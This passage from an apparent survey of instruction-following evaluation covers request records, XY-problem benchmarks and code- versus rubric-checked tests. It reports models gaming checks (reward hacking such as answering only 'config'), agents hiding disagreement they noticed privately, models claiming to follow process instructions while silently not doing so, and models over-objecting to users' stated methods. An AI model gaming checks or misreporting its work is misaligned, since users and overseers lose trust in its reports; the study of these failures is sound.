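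Relying on users' later messages takes very little work if the evaluator already has the conversations, but users change their minds. If the tenant reads a draft and writes, "Actually, ask her to drop the increase," that could be a correction or a new idea that came from the draft. Happy users and users who give up often write nothing more, so records that rely on later messages will contain too many cases where the response went wrong in a fixable way.

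The evaluator can also first decide what an imaginary user wants and then write a request for it. This leaves no doubt about the intent, and the only work is the writing. But someone who knows the intent will tend to write a clearer request than a real user would, and will include only the misunderstandings they can imagine.

The automatic tests by Balepur and colleagues had a similar limitation. The researchers created synthetic users by pairing research questions with sets of papers by real scientists. Their assistant scored higher than every rival on three of five measures of report quality, but the tests did not reveal the nine flaws that real users found.

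### Requests with more than one fair reading

Many requests don't have a single correct record of what the user asked. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 prompts from five existing datasets and had GPT-4o label each one, allowing several labels per prompt. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Only about 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?"

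#### Supplying the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues add follow-up questions and answers to the prompt. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added question might be "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". Language models wrote the questions and answers, with about nine questions per prompt. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

Malaviya and colleagues then compared pairs of models with and without the added context. These are the shares of wins for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

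| Who saw the context | Human evaluators (GPT-4o – Gemini) | Judge models (GPT-4o – Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% – 49% | 39% – 53% |
| Only the evaluators | 41% – 51% | 54% – 46% |
| The evaluators and both models | 53% – 33% | 68% – 32% |

When only the evaluators saw the context, the responses they judged were still written without it. The judge models changed their winner for all three pairs of models, switching from Gemini to GPT-4o in one of them. The human evaluators didn't change their winner for any pair.

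Human judges changed which model they preferred only when GPT-4o and Gemini also saw the context and could write different responses. That setup tests how well a model adapts to what it knows about a user, which is a different skill from answering a question well without context. The samples of human judgments were also small. Without context, Gemini led 49% to 40%, or about 40 wins to 33, which could easily be luck.

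When only the evaluators saw the context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among judge models and by 3 to 5 among people, although the human increases weren't statistically significant. Some of the human increase may come from the procedure, because people with context first checked each response against every follow-up answer, a checklist that people without context didn't have. The result is still encouraging for request records, which are also checklists.

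However, the added context describes an invented user, so it can help evaluators judge whether a response suits someone with hypertension, but not whether the person who originally asked about coffee has it.

#### Listing the acceptable readings

The alternative is to leave the request alone and record every fair reading. In another example from Saparina and Lapata, a passage lists the states that ruled Silesia. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The user could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the one after it (the early Polish state) or the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire). The record would list all three with their answers. Such lists are usually short. In the two datasets Saparina and Lapata used for training, ambiguous questions averaged between two and three answers.

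Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to produce these lists itself, with an answer for each interpretation. It found all the valid answers for 61% of ambiguous questions about passages and 74% of ambiguous database requests. To check whether the interpretations explained the answers, they took 30 ambiguous examples from each dataset, which gave 172 interpretation-answer pairs. Three annotators saw each pair with its full context and judged whether the interpretation fitted the answer, even if the answer was wrong. On average, they judged that it did for 90.0% of the passage pairs and 91.7% of the database pairs. All three agreed on 81% of the passage pairs and 84% of the database pairs.

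These are good results, but they don't show that a user could have meant each interpretation. The interpretation "the 14th-century ruler" fits the answer "the Holy Roman Empire" even if nobody would ask for it with the words "What other state ruled it?" The annotators also saw the interpretation and the answer together, so a sensible answer could make a strange interpretation look reasonable. For a request record, people should approve the interpretations before any answers exist.

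Anyone using a model's list of possible meanings should also expect to delete some of them. On passage questions with only one meaning, 41% of the answers from Saparina and Lapata's model matched the correct answer, largely because the model kept adding alternatives.

The record must also specify whether a response has to cover every reading or may choose one. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told their judge model to reward a response to an ambiguous question if it gave balanced interpretations or asked for clarification, and to penalise needless requests for clarification. That seems reasonable for the question about Silesia, but someone who wants an email to send this afternoon would probably prefer one good draft to three alternatives.

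### A full record for the landlord email

The record mainly lists the six constraints in the landlord request, in enough detail for two people to mark the same response the same way.

| Constraint | Met by | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the landlord | Text the user could send her | Advice on how to write to her |
| Ask to delay the increase | A request that it start later | A request to cancel or reduce it |
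| Until June | June as the new date | "A few months", or another month |
| Polite | A courteous request | A threat, accusation or demand |
| Under 120 words | At most 119 words, including the greeting and sign-off | 120 words or more |
| No mention of moving | Silence on the subject | A statement or hint, such as "while I decide whether to stay" |

An evaluator could reasonably choose differently, for example by leaving the sign-off out of the word count. It matters more that the evaluator decides before knowing which model wrote 118 words and which wrote 123.

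Below the constraints, the record lists what a response may assume: the user is the tenant, the landlord already knows about the increase, and the user is willing to pay the higher rent from June. The email may include a greeting, a word of thanks and a space for the user's name.

It may not invent a reason for the delay, such as a lost job or a medical bill, make up the landlord's name, or claim that the increase is illegal. It also may not promise that the tenant will stay. A line like "I look forward to many more years here" doesn't mention moving out, so a marker who checks only the six constraints might accept it, but it could badly mislead the landlord.

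Two phrases in the user's message have more than one reading. "Until June" most naturally means the higher rent starts on June 1, but some people would take it to include June. The user also wrote that the landlord wants to raise the rent "in March", which is probably when the increase takes effect, though it could be when she plans to announce it. An email that repeats the user's words is acceptable under any of these readings. One that says "from July 1" uses the less natural reading and may ask for a month more than the user wanted, so the record lists it as a failure.

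Finally, the record gives the intended request, which is to keep paying the old rent until June without upsetting the landlord. The evaluator inferred this and should label it as an inference. Asking the user would be better. The user might reply that a new job starts in June and that the landlord can be told about it. The evaluator would then have to add the job to both the prompt and the record, since the model can't use a reason it wasn't given.

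## When the stated request would not achieve the user's goal

The landlord email would probably get the tenant some of what they want, so a model that follows the request also serves the tenant's goal. Other requests would not achieve the user's goal even if the model followed them. For example, someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes might ask how to make it thicker, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Suggesting cornstarch answers the question, but the frosting will still slide off. This example comes from Wiggers (2026), who announced the benchmark *XYBench* for Ai2.

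Programmers call this the XY problem. A person wants to achieve X (the intended request), assumes that method Y will do it, and asks only about Y (the stated request). A familiar example is "How do I parse XML with regular expressions?" XML is a text format that keeps data between opening and closing tags, which can be nested. A regular expression is a search pattern for text. A simple pattern that runs from an opening "section" tag to the next closing one works if no section contains another. If one does, the match stops at the end of the inner section and cuts off the rest of the outer one. Someone who wants the data out of the file (X) would usually do better with a parser, a program that keeps track of the nesting, than with a regular expression (Y).

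Checking facts doesn't help much with this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions that assume something false about health, science or general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did 2–11% better than other models but still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions. Someone could look up those assumptions, but the question about XML involves a poor choice of tool and contains no false statement to look up.

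### Where the XYBench questions come from

*XYBench* (Yerukola et al., 2026) contains 8,115 English questions of this kind from four sources. It won the best resource paper award at EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing.

| Source | Questions | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,557 | Real programming questions where an answer or comment mentions an "XY problem" |
| Stack Exchange | 184 | Real questions from 17 related sites, on subjects such as electronics and Unix |
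| Chosen by hand | 102 | Questions about cooking, DIY, sewing and so on, from forums, Reddit and conversations at work |
| WikiHow | 6,272 | Questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented from how-to articles |

More than three-quarters of the questions are synthetic, so an average over the whole benchmark mostly describes how models handle invented users.

For the two Stack sites, Yerukola and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer the stated and intended requests from each question's three highest-scoring answers and its accepted answer. They then reworded the questions slightly, in case models had memorised the originals. GPT-5 judged whether answering the stated request or the intended one would help the user more, and the researchers dropped questions where answering the stated request was good enough. They chose a filtering model from a different company so that the data wouldn't reflect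 the biases of a single model family. The Stack Overflow set started with 1,780 questions.

The WikiHow questions began with about 2,500 articles. In each, Claude looked for a step that beginners get wrong with serious results, then wrote a question that someone might ask after making that mistake. It removed clues that would reveal the real goal and added circumstances that made the stated request sound natural, such as not wanting to waste expensive powdered sugar.

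People then checked samples of the labels. All five items they checked were right for 84.0% of 100 Stack Overflow questions, but for only 68.5% of 400 WikiHow questions. The stated request was right in 72.3% of the WikiHow sample, so only about 4% had a correct stated request and an error elsewhere. Most of the faulty WikiHow labels therefore had the wrong stated request, which is odd because that should be the easy part. The invented circumstances may be the cause, if they leave it unclear which of several things the user is asking for.

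A 16% error rate in the Stack Overflow labels is low enough for comparing models but too high for deciding whether a particular response failed. Anyone who uses the WikiHow questions to find individual failures will probably have to correct nearly a third of the labels first.

### Including the better solution and focusing on it

Yerukola and colleagues divide a good response into three parts: a solution to the stated request, an explanation of why that request doesn't suit the goal, and a solution to the intended request. For the XML question, a good response would give a pattern that matches the tags, warn that it breaks on nested tags, and recommend using a parser. If the stated request is impossible, saying so counts as the first part.

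Model responses tend to be long and offer many alternatives, and a phrase like "the best way is" may introduce something the response doesn't end up recommending. So the judge model splits each response into units instead of giving a single verdict on the whole response. The scores cover whether the response includes a solution to the intended request, whether it focuses on that solution, and whether it identifies the misconception.

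On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested included a solution to the real goal in 59–71% of their responses but focused on it in only 35–41%. For every model, then, at least 18% of responses contained the better solution without making it the main advice. A beginner who copies the first block of code from such a response will miss that solution.

The highest-scoring human answers focused on the real goal 55% of the time. This comparison probably favors the humans, because Claude inferred the "real goal" partly from those same answers. If the top answer misjudged what the asker wanted, the label may be wrong in the same way, and a model that read the question correctly would lose credit for it. The 55% isn't a good target either, because votes on Stack Overflow come from everyone who finds the page, including people who searched for Y because they need Y.

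#### Choosing a good answer and writing one

When the models had to choose between two answers, they chose the one focused on the user's goal over the one focused on the stated request 71–84% of the time. Yerukola and colleagues take this as evidence that models can identify the better answer but don't write it themselves.

That is plausible, but the test makes recognition rather easy. The model sees the two answers side by side, so it doesn't have to think of an alternative to Y on its own. The questions had also passed a filter in which GPT-5 made much the same choice. Other language models will tend to agree with GPT-5, so some of the 71–84% is a result of the filter.

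An experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence about why the models fall short. When the Stack Overflow questions included an extra line asking the model to correct any misconception, the share of responses that identified the misconception rose by 10–22 percentage points. The models could evidently spot many misconceptions they hadn't been mentioning. But the focus of the responses hardly changed, so the models seem to have added a warning and still addressed Y.

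#### Claude as author and judge

A Claude Sonnet model also scores the responses, so when a Claude model is tested, one closely related model scores its responses against labels written by another. Using GPT-5 as a filter doesn't remove this problem, because the filter only determines which questions stay in. As with GAMUT's rubrics, changing the judge would test only the scoring. To test the labels, somebody would have to write intended requests for a few hundred questions without seeing Claude's.

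### Bad advice in the middle of a task

An XY problem can do more damage when the model itself acts on the request. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. (They swap the letters, using X for the method and Y for the goal.) They took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to each one, such as "I think you need to update sshd_config" in a task where changing that file wouldn't help. They kept the original instructions and the tests that decide whether the agent succeeded.

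The table shows each model's gain or loss as a percentage of its original score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, fell from 67.4% to 36.0% on Terminal-Bench, a relative loss of 46.7%.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
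| MCP-Atlas (finding and using tools) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (long software tasks) | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 looks the most resistant, but the models didn't all receive the same suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model wrote its own misleading advice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT 5.5. A model may be unusually likely to follow misleading advice it wrote itself. The fairest comparison on Terminal-Bench is therefore between Claude and GPT 5.5, and Claude still did much better.

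One advantage of this design over XYBench is that nobody has to guess the goal, because the task states it and a test checks whether it is met. Interpreting the request is also easier, since the agent can read both the goal and the bad suggestion, whereas the person asking about XML never mentions wanting the data.

#### Noticing the problem without telling the user

In τ²-bench, Wu and colleagues compared the agent's private reasoning with what it told a simulated customer. The three Gemini models identified the flaw in the customer's suggestion, or the company policy that ruled it out, in about 92% of conversations. But in 23% to 34% of those cases, their replies never expressed disagreement. An evaluator who read only those replies would probably conclude that the models had missed the problem.

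The researchers also sorted the cases where agents went along with bad advice. In most of them (54% to 89%, depending on the model), the agent accepted the suggestion as fact. In 2% to 19%, it expressed doubt but complied anyway. These results are slightly at odds with the 92%, but the conversations behind that figure involved written company policies, which probably make a bad suggestion easier to spot than a wrong guess about a software bug.

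Adding a general warning about XY problems to the agent's instructions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 46.7% to 18.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the loss barely changed, from 10.9% without the warning to 11.1% with it. Customers who kept insisting until the agent explained itself increased the loss in most cases, but never by more than about five points.

Every suggestion in XYEval is wrong by design, so an agent that ignored all advice from users would score no worse. That agent would be much less useful in practice, because users often know where the bug is. The results show how easily bad advice misleads an agent, but not whether the agent can tell bad advice from good.

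### What should count as success

Before scoring responses to an XY question, an evaluator has to decide what a successful response is. One could require the response to do what the user literally asked, to achieve the goal behind the request, or to do what the user asked while pointing out the problem. These standards give different results for the XML question:

| Response | Literal request | Inferred goal | Literal request with the concern stated |
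|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern only | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A pattern, then a warning and a mention of parsers | Pass | Partial | Pass |
| A parser and the reason for it, with no pattern | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A parser and the reason for it, then a pattern | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The case for the literal standard is that users know things the model doesn't. Responses are also much easier to score against it, because two people are more likely to agree on whether a response contains a regular expression than on what the user wanted but didn't say.

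The case for addressing the user's inferred goal is stronger in medicine. According to *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues), patients' questions often contain false assumptions that the patients don't notice, and responding safely usually means correcting the assumption and then addressing the patient's actual situation instead of the original question. For example, if a patient asks how to space out doses of a drug they shouldn't be taking, it is dangerous to give a dosing schedule, even one that ends with a warning.

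AI developers' published rules are closest to the last standard. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should help with the task in most situations. If the conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the assistant should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" and then respect the user's decision. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants code changed so that its tests pass. If the only solution the assistant can find is code that recognises those particular tests, it should tell the user.

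Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", which is too general to decide most cases by itself. But its list of good professional habits includes "flagging when a course of action seems mistaken or suboptimal" while leaving the final decision to the person Claude is working for. The constitution also allows Claude to suggest a safer route to the user's goal when it declines a task, but not to take that route unless the user asks.

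Under these rules, a response that gives the pattern and then warns that it breaks on nested tags is good. XYBench would mark the same response down for its focus. The 35–41% therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate by the developers' standard. The share of responses that identify the misconception is more relevant to that standard. An agent that notices a problem and says nothing fails by the developers' standard even if it completes the task. An agent that silently does X instead of Y also fails, and such overrides belong with the other changes nobody requested.

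### Users who ask for Y and mean Y

Experts often ask for a specific method because they have already ruled out the alternatives. A programmer may need a regular expression because the files come from one machine in a fixed, flat layout, or because the program has to run where no parser is available. Experts tend to leave out such reasons because they seem obvious or would make the question longer. A response that lectures them on parsers wastes their time, and if it also leaves out the regular expression, they have to ask again. Programmers often complain about this on forums.

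XYBench can't measure how often models answer a stated request that would not achieve the user's goal. Its questions come from Stack Overflow threads where someone, usually not the asker, mentioned an XY problem. Outsiders can easily misjudge what someone wanted, as they did with the search queries studied by Verberne and colleagues. The filter then removed questions where a plain answer was good enough, so a model that questioned every user's method would do very well on the rest.

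Suppose 50 of every 1,000 how-to questions ask about a method that would not achieve the user's goal. A model that catches 80% of those and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest will raise 40 useful objections and 95 useless ones. A benchmark made up entirely of questions with bad methods would measure the 80% but miss the wrong objections.

There is some evidence that models go too far in looking beyond the literal request. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, tested nine models on more than 3,000 examples built around changes of context. The models were consistently worse at literal readings than at working out implied meanings, and they sometimes read things into a text that weren't there. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of a question's assumptions makes answers to ordinary questions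 worse. One prompt has a model list the assumptions, and another has it mark them "true" or "false" with no explanation. A model that isn't sure cannot indicate its uncertainty, and could easily abandon a correct answer.

An evaluator can test for this by pairing each XY question with a version in which Y is the right choice. For example, the second version of "How do I parse XML with regular expressions?" could add "The files are flat and I can't install or import anything." A good model should recommend a parser in the first case and write the pattern in the second. The questions that GPT-5 filtered out of XYBench might also include usable controls, although a person should check them first.

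When the evaluator can't tell whether the user is an expert or a beginner, the safest standard for a chat is probably that the response should fulfill the literal request and state the concern. This gives an expert only one extra sentence to read and still gives a beginner a chance to change course. If following the stated request could cause serious harm, the response should put the warning and the better solution first.

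The landlord request can become an XY problem too. Suppose the tenant lives somewhere that limits rent increases to 5%. By asking only to delay an 8% increase, the tenant would accept a higher rent from June than the landlord may be allowed to charge. A good response would provide the email as requested, then add a separate note that some places limit rent increases and that the tenant may want to check before sending it. The record can list that note as acceptable, but it has to stay outside the email so that the landlord won't read it. A response that replaces the email with a guide to housing law still fails. If the model can send the email itself, it should raise the point before sending it.

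## Choosing between code-checked and rubric-checked instruction tests

Code-checked tests include only requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Rubric-checked tests can include any requirement phrased as a yes-or-no question, which a person or, far more often, a judge model answers. Code checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time, which helps explain why developers report their scores so widely. But code checks are a poor measure of whether a response addresses the user's question, because a response can pass every check without doing the task.

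### How a code-checked test works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known code-checked test. It has 25 types of instruction, such as "answer with at most N words", "include these keywords" and "use no commas". To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues added one to three of these instructions at random to ordinary tasks. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and checked the prompts by hand, ending up with 541. Some of the instructions are hard to break. For example, one prompt sets a 487-word limit for a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, although the sample answer needs only about ten words.

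A short program checks each instruction and returns true or false. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so a response can fail over something trivial. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks for bold text break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added loose scoring, in which the program also checks copies of the response without the asterisks, without the first line, without the last line, and with every combination of these changes. The instruction counts as followed if any of the eight versions passes.

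Suppose a model writes "Sure, here's a draft you could send:" above a 115-word landlord email. The response has 122 words, so it fails the 120-word limit under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring, which deletes the first line. The loose result is correct, since the user won't send that line. But if the email itself has 122 words and starts with a three-word greeting on its own line, loose scoring deletes the greeting and passes an email that is too long.

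An evaluator can also count either the instructions a model followed or the prompts in which it followed every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions under strict scoring but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. Loose scoring raised these figures to 85.4% and 79.3%, so an "IFEval score" could be any of four numbers.

### Whether IFEval still separates leading models

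IFEval no longer separates leading models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 some models with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above 80%. In the same study, extra training raised the score of Tülu 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, from 82.4% to 92.2%. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as near perfect on IFEval, citing developers' reports from 2024 and 2025. A difference of a point or two between leading models means very little, given that loose scoring alone added 2.4 points to GPT-4's per-prompt score. The test can still show that a small model is weak or that an update has broken something.

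Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a harder test with 58 new types of constraint. They attached these to unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. The test has 300 prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it in 2025.

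Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench before the extra training. Pyatkin and colleagues see gaps like this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's 25 instruction types but can't apply the skill to others. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap. In one of their experiments, models trained on a different range of numbers from IFEval's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on IFEval's range than models trained on it. But Pyatkin and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap would exist even without overfitting.

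These constraints are still hard for newer models, at least in combination. The code-checked half of ComplexIF, a benchmark from Xu and colleagues, reuses 54 of the 58 types. Each task gives up to three of these constraints at different points in a conversation, and code checks the final response. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of 1,245 tasks.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

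Suppose an evaluator turns the landlord request into code. The email must have fewer than 120 words, contain "rent", "8%" and "June", and not contain "move" or "moving". This text passes:

> Rent 8% March June. Thank you.

Suppose a response must not mention moving out, and a code check enforces this with a list of forbidden words that includes "move". The check rejects "Could we move the increase to June?", which isn't about moving out, but accepts "I'm deciding whether to stay", which hints at it. A longer list would catch that hint, but it would also reject more innocent sentences.

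Leading models sometimes write responses much like the one above. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Code checked the constraints, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 without the added constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the code check but scored 2.00.

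Across the models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. This matters when comparing models on Artificial Analysis, a popular AI evaluation website, because its instruction-following score consists only of IFBench constraint checks.

The ratings may exaggerate the problem. The judges rated each response as an answer to the request alone, so a text with every *N*th word in French would look strange to them even if it was the best possible response. Models that obey more of these constraints will write strange texts more often and lose points for it. But that can't explain a reply of five numbers, and an experiment with smaller models makes it unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

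#### Training on the checks

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and learns to produce more of those that earn a reward. Developers can use the code checks themselves as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model then earns more reward without getting better at the task. Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of small models on code checks and tested them on IFBench:

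| Reward | Prompts with all constraints met | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Code checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Code checks with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

A developer who looked only at the constraint scores would choose the model trained on code checks alone. When one such model was asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, it responded only with "config" and passed the check.

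Yoon and colleagues also looked separately at prompts where a model had met the constraints both before and after training on code checks. Quality still fell by 1.26 points. Both sets of responses met the same odd constraints, so their oddness can't explain the drop.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the code checks miss. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

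The left side is the probability of the response given the whole prompt. The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which code checks approximate. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. "Config" scores perfectly on the first factor but terribly on the second.

Yoon and colleagues' correction, CALIF, adds a small bonus for responses whose likelihood given the request alone falls within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt with and without its constraints, and the likelihoods of those two answers set the bottom and top of the range. A response above the range gets no bonus, because very predictable text is often repetitive. When they rewarded likelihood without a range, one model's average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

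Two other groups saw similar reward hacking. A model from Pyatkin and colleagues answered a maths problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords over and over. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same kind of code checks. Its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, while its median response to a separate set of prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 with further training.

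Without training anything, an evaluator can use part of Yoon and colleagues' design by running each prompt with and without its constraints and scoring how well both responses answer the request. A much lower score for the constrained response suggests that the model is meeting the constraints at the expense of the task.

### Tests with written criteria

A rubric can include the question "Does the email ask the landlord to delay the increase?" The six-word text above would fail it. *InFoBench* (2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 such yes-or-no questions, including whether the response gives a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The score is the share of requirements satisfied, so a response that meets five of the landlord request's six requirements would get 83%.

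Later tests differ mainly in who writes the criteria. He, Li and colleagues at Meta released AdvancedIF in 2025, with expert-written criteria for 1,645 prompts. The prompts include long conversations and standing instructions from a system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation). *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score only about 75% on AdvancedIF.

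#### ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies human-written data to AI developers, have a public benchmark of 75 prompts on tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Experts wrote 1,559 criteria for it, about 21 per prompt. Before writing any criteria, an expert reads several responses and states the user's intent. For example, someone might ask for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would meet a criterion based on the literal request, but it would be of little use to someone that fluent.

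That step helps the criteria match the intended request, but it would be safer to write down the intent before reading any responses, as in a request record.

Each expert also tests the criteria on a judge model. The expert marks a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The expert fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely.

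Gemini 3.1 Pro led in June 2026, meeting every criterion in 40.4% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Seven models scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, and 75 prompts are probably too few to rank them. Mehta and colleagues say the difficulty arises naturally from realistic prompts, but they also describe adjusting tasks until leading models often failed them. The 40.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model gets ordinary professional requests right.

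#### LIFT

Experts are expensive, so Goldstein and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, write the criteria for LIFT. Most of its 784 tasks require a document with a set outline and constraints on particular sections. For example, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and trace the event back to its first official tournament. Code checks some of the constraints, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, judges the rest.

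Kimi K3 had the best average score (0.90 out of 1). GPT-5.5 came first on documents with an outline (0.96) but scored only 0.71 when every constraint applied to the whole response, as in the landlord request. The benchmark may account for some of that drop, because Goldstein and colleagues don't check whether a task's constraints contradict each other. Contradictions are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text.

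The scores may also be too high. When Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 texts that people had rejected. Under their formula, a response with perfect formatting and no real content could also score well above zero, although they say it would score close to zero. The formula puts 90% of the weight on everything except the outline, including code-checked details such as keywords and emoji. If half of those constraints are code-checked, a response that meets only that half still scores at least 0.45. However, training on LIFT's rewards didn't make responses shrink to a few words, so the content criteria seem to help.

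#### The rubric half of ComplexIF

Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 examples from AdvancedIF and had it write new tasks and criteria in the same style. They scored each response with three judge models and averaged the results. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, meeting every criterion in 76.5% of tasks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 72.9%.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, Claude's lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.6. The researchers also kept a task only if Claude Opus 4.6 met all its criteria at least once in eight attempts. This removed tasks too hard for Claude but kept those too hard only for Gemini, and changing the judge can't correct for that.

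| Test | Who wrote the criteria | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Human experts | A judge model | About 75% |
| ComplexConstraints | Human experts | A judge model | 40.4% of responses perfect (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LIFT | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 4 31B and code | 0.90 on average (Kimi K3) |
| ComplexIF, rubric half | Claude Opus 4.6, from human examples | Three judge models and code | 76.5% of responses perfect (Claude Opus 4.6) |

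The last column can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty, because LIFT averages over constraints while ComplexConstraints and ComplexIF count perfect responses.

### Average scores and perfect responses

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, the share of perfect responses is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the same model scores 95% on average and 60% under all-or-nothing scoring. With 20 criteria, the second figure falls to 36%.

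If responses meet 95% of ten criteria on average, the share that meet all ten can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if every flawed response misses exactly one criterion, and 95% if every flawed response misses all ten. Misses usually aren't independent, so an evaluator has to count the perfect responses rather than estimate their share from the average.

In the rubric half of ComplexIF, tasks had an average of 6.8 criteria, and models met 90.6% of criteria on average. If misses were independent, about 51% of responses would meet every criterion, but about 65% did. Most of the difference is probably because misses cluster in the same responses, although variation in the number of criteria per task also contributes.

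All-or-nothing scores magnify differences between good models. On ComplexConstraints, GPT-5.5 met every criterion in 38.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in only 4.9%. If misses were independent and every task had 21 criteria, the models would be meeting about 96% and 87% of individual criteria, which is a real but much smaller difference.

They also magnify marking errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a response meets, and each response has 21 criteria, a flawless model would get full marks on only about 81% of its responses.

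All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when the user will send or publish the response without editing it. An average is better for tracking gradual progress, or when the user can easily fix a small slip. Neither reflects how much each constraint matters unless the evaluator adds weights, as Hao and colleagues do in their Constraint Score. In the landlord email, going three words over the limit and revealing a possible move each count as one failed constraint out of six. The simplest solution is to report serious failures separately.

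### Instructions about how to do the work

Suppose the tenant had added, "Read my lease before you write this." The email might look the same whether or not the model opened the lease, so neither code nor a judge could tell from the email alone.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions of this kind. In one example, an auditor tells a model to open fifty files one at a time, without scripts. The model agrees, then summarises them all with a single command. In 60 sessions with the default wording, none of the six models followed such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow them in all ten sessions but never did. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

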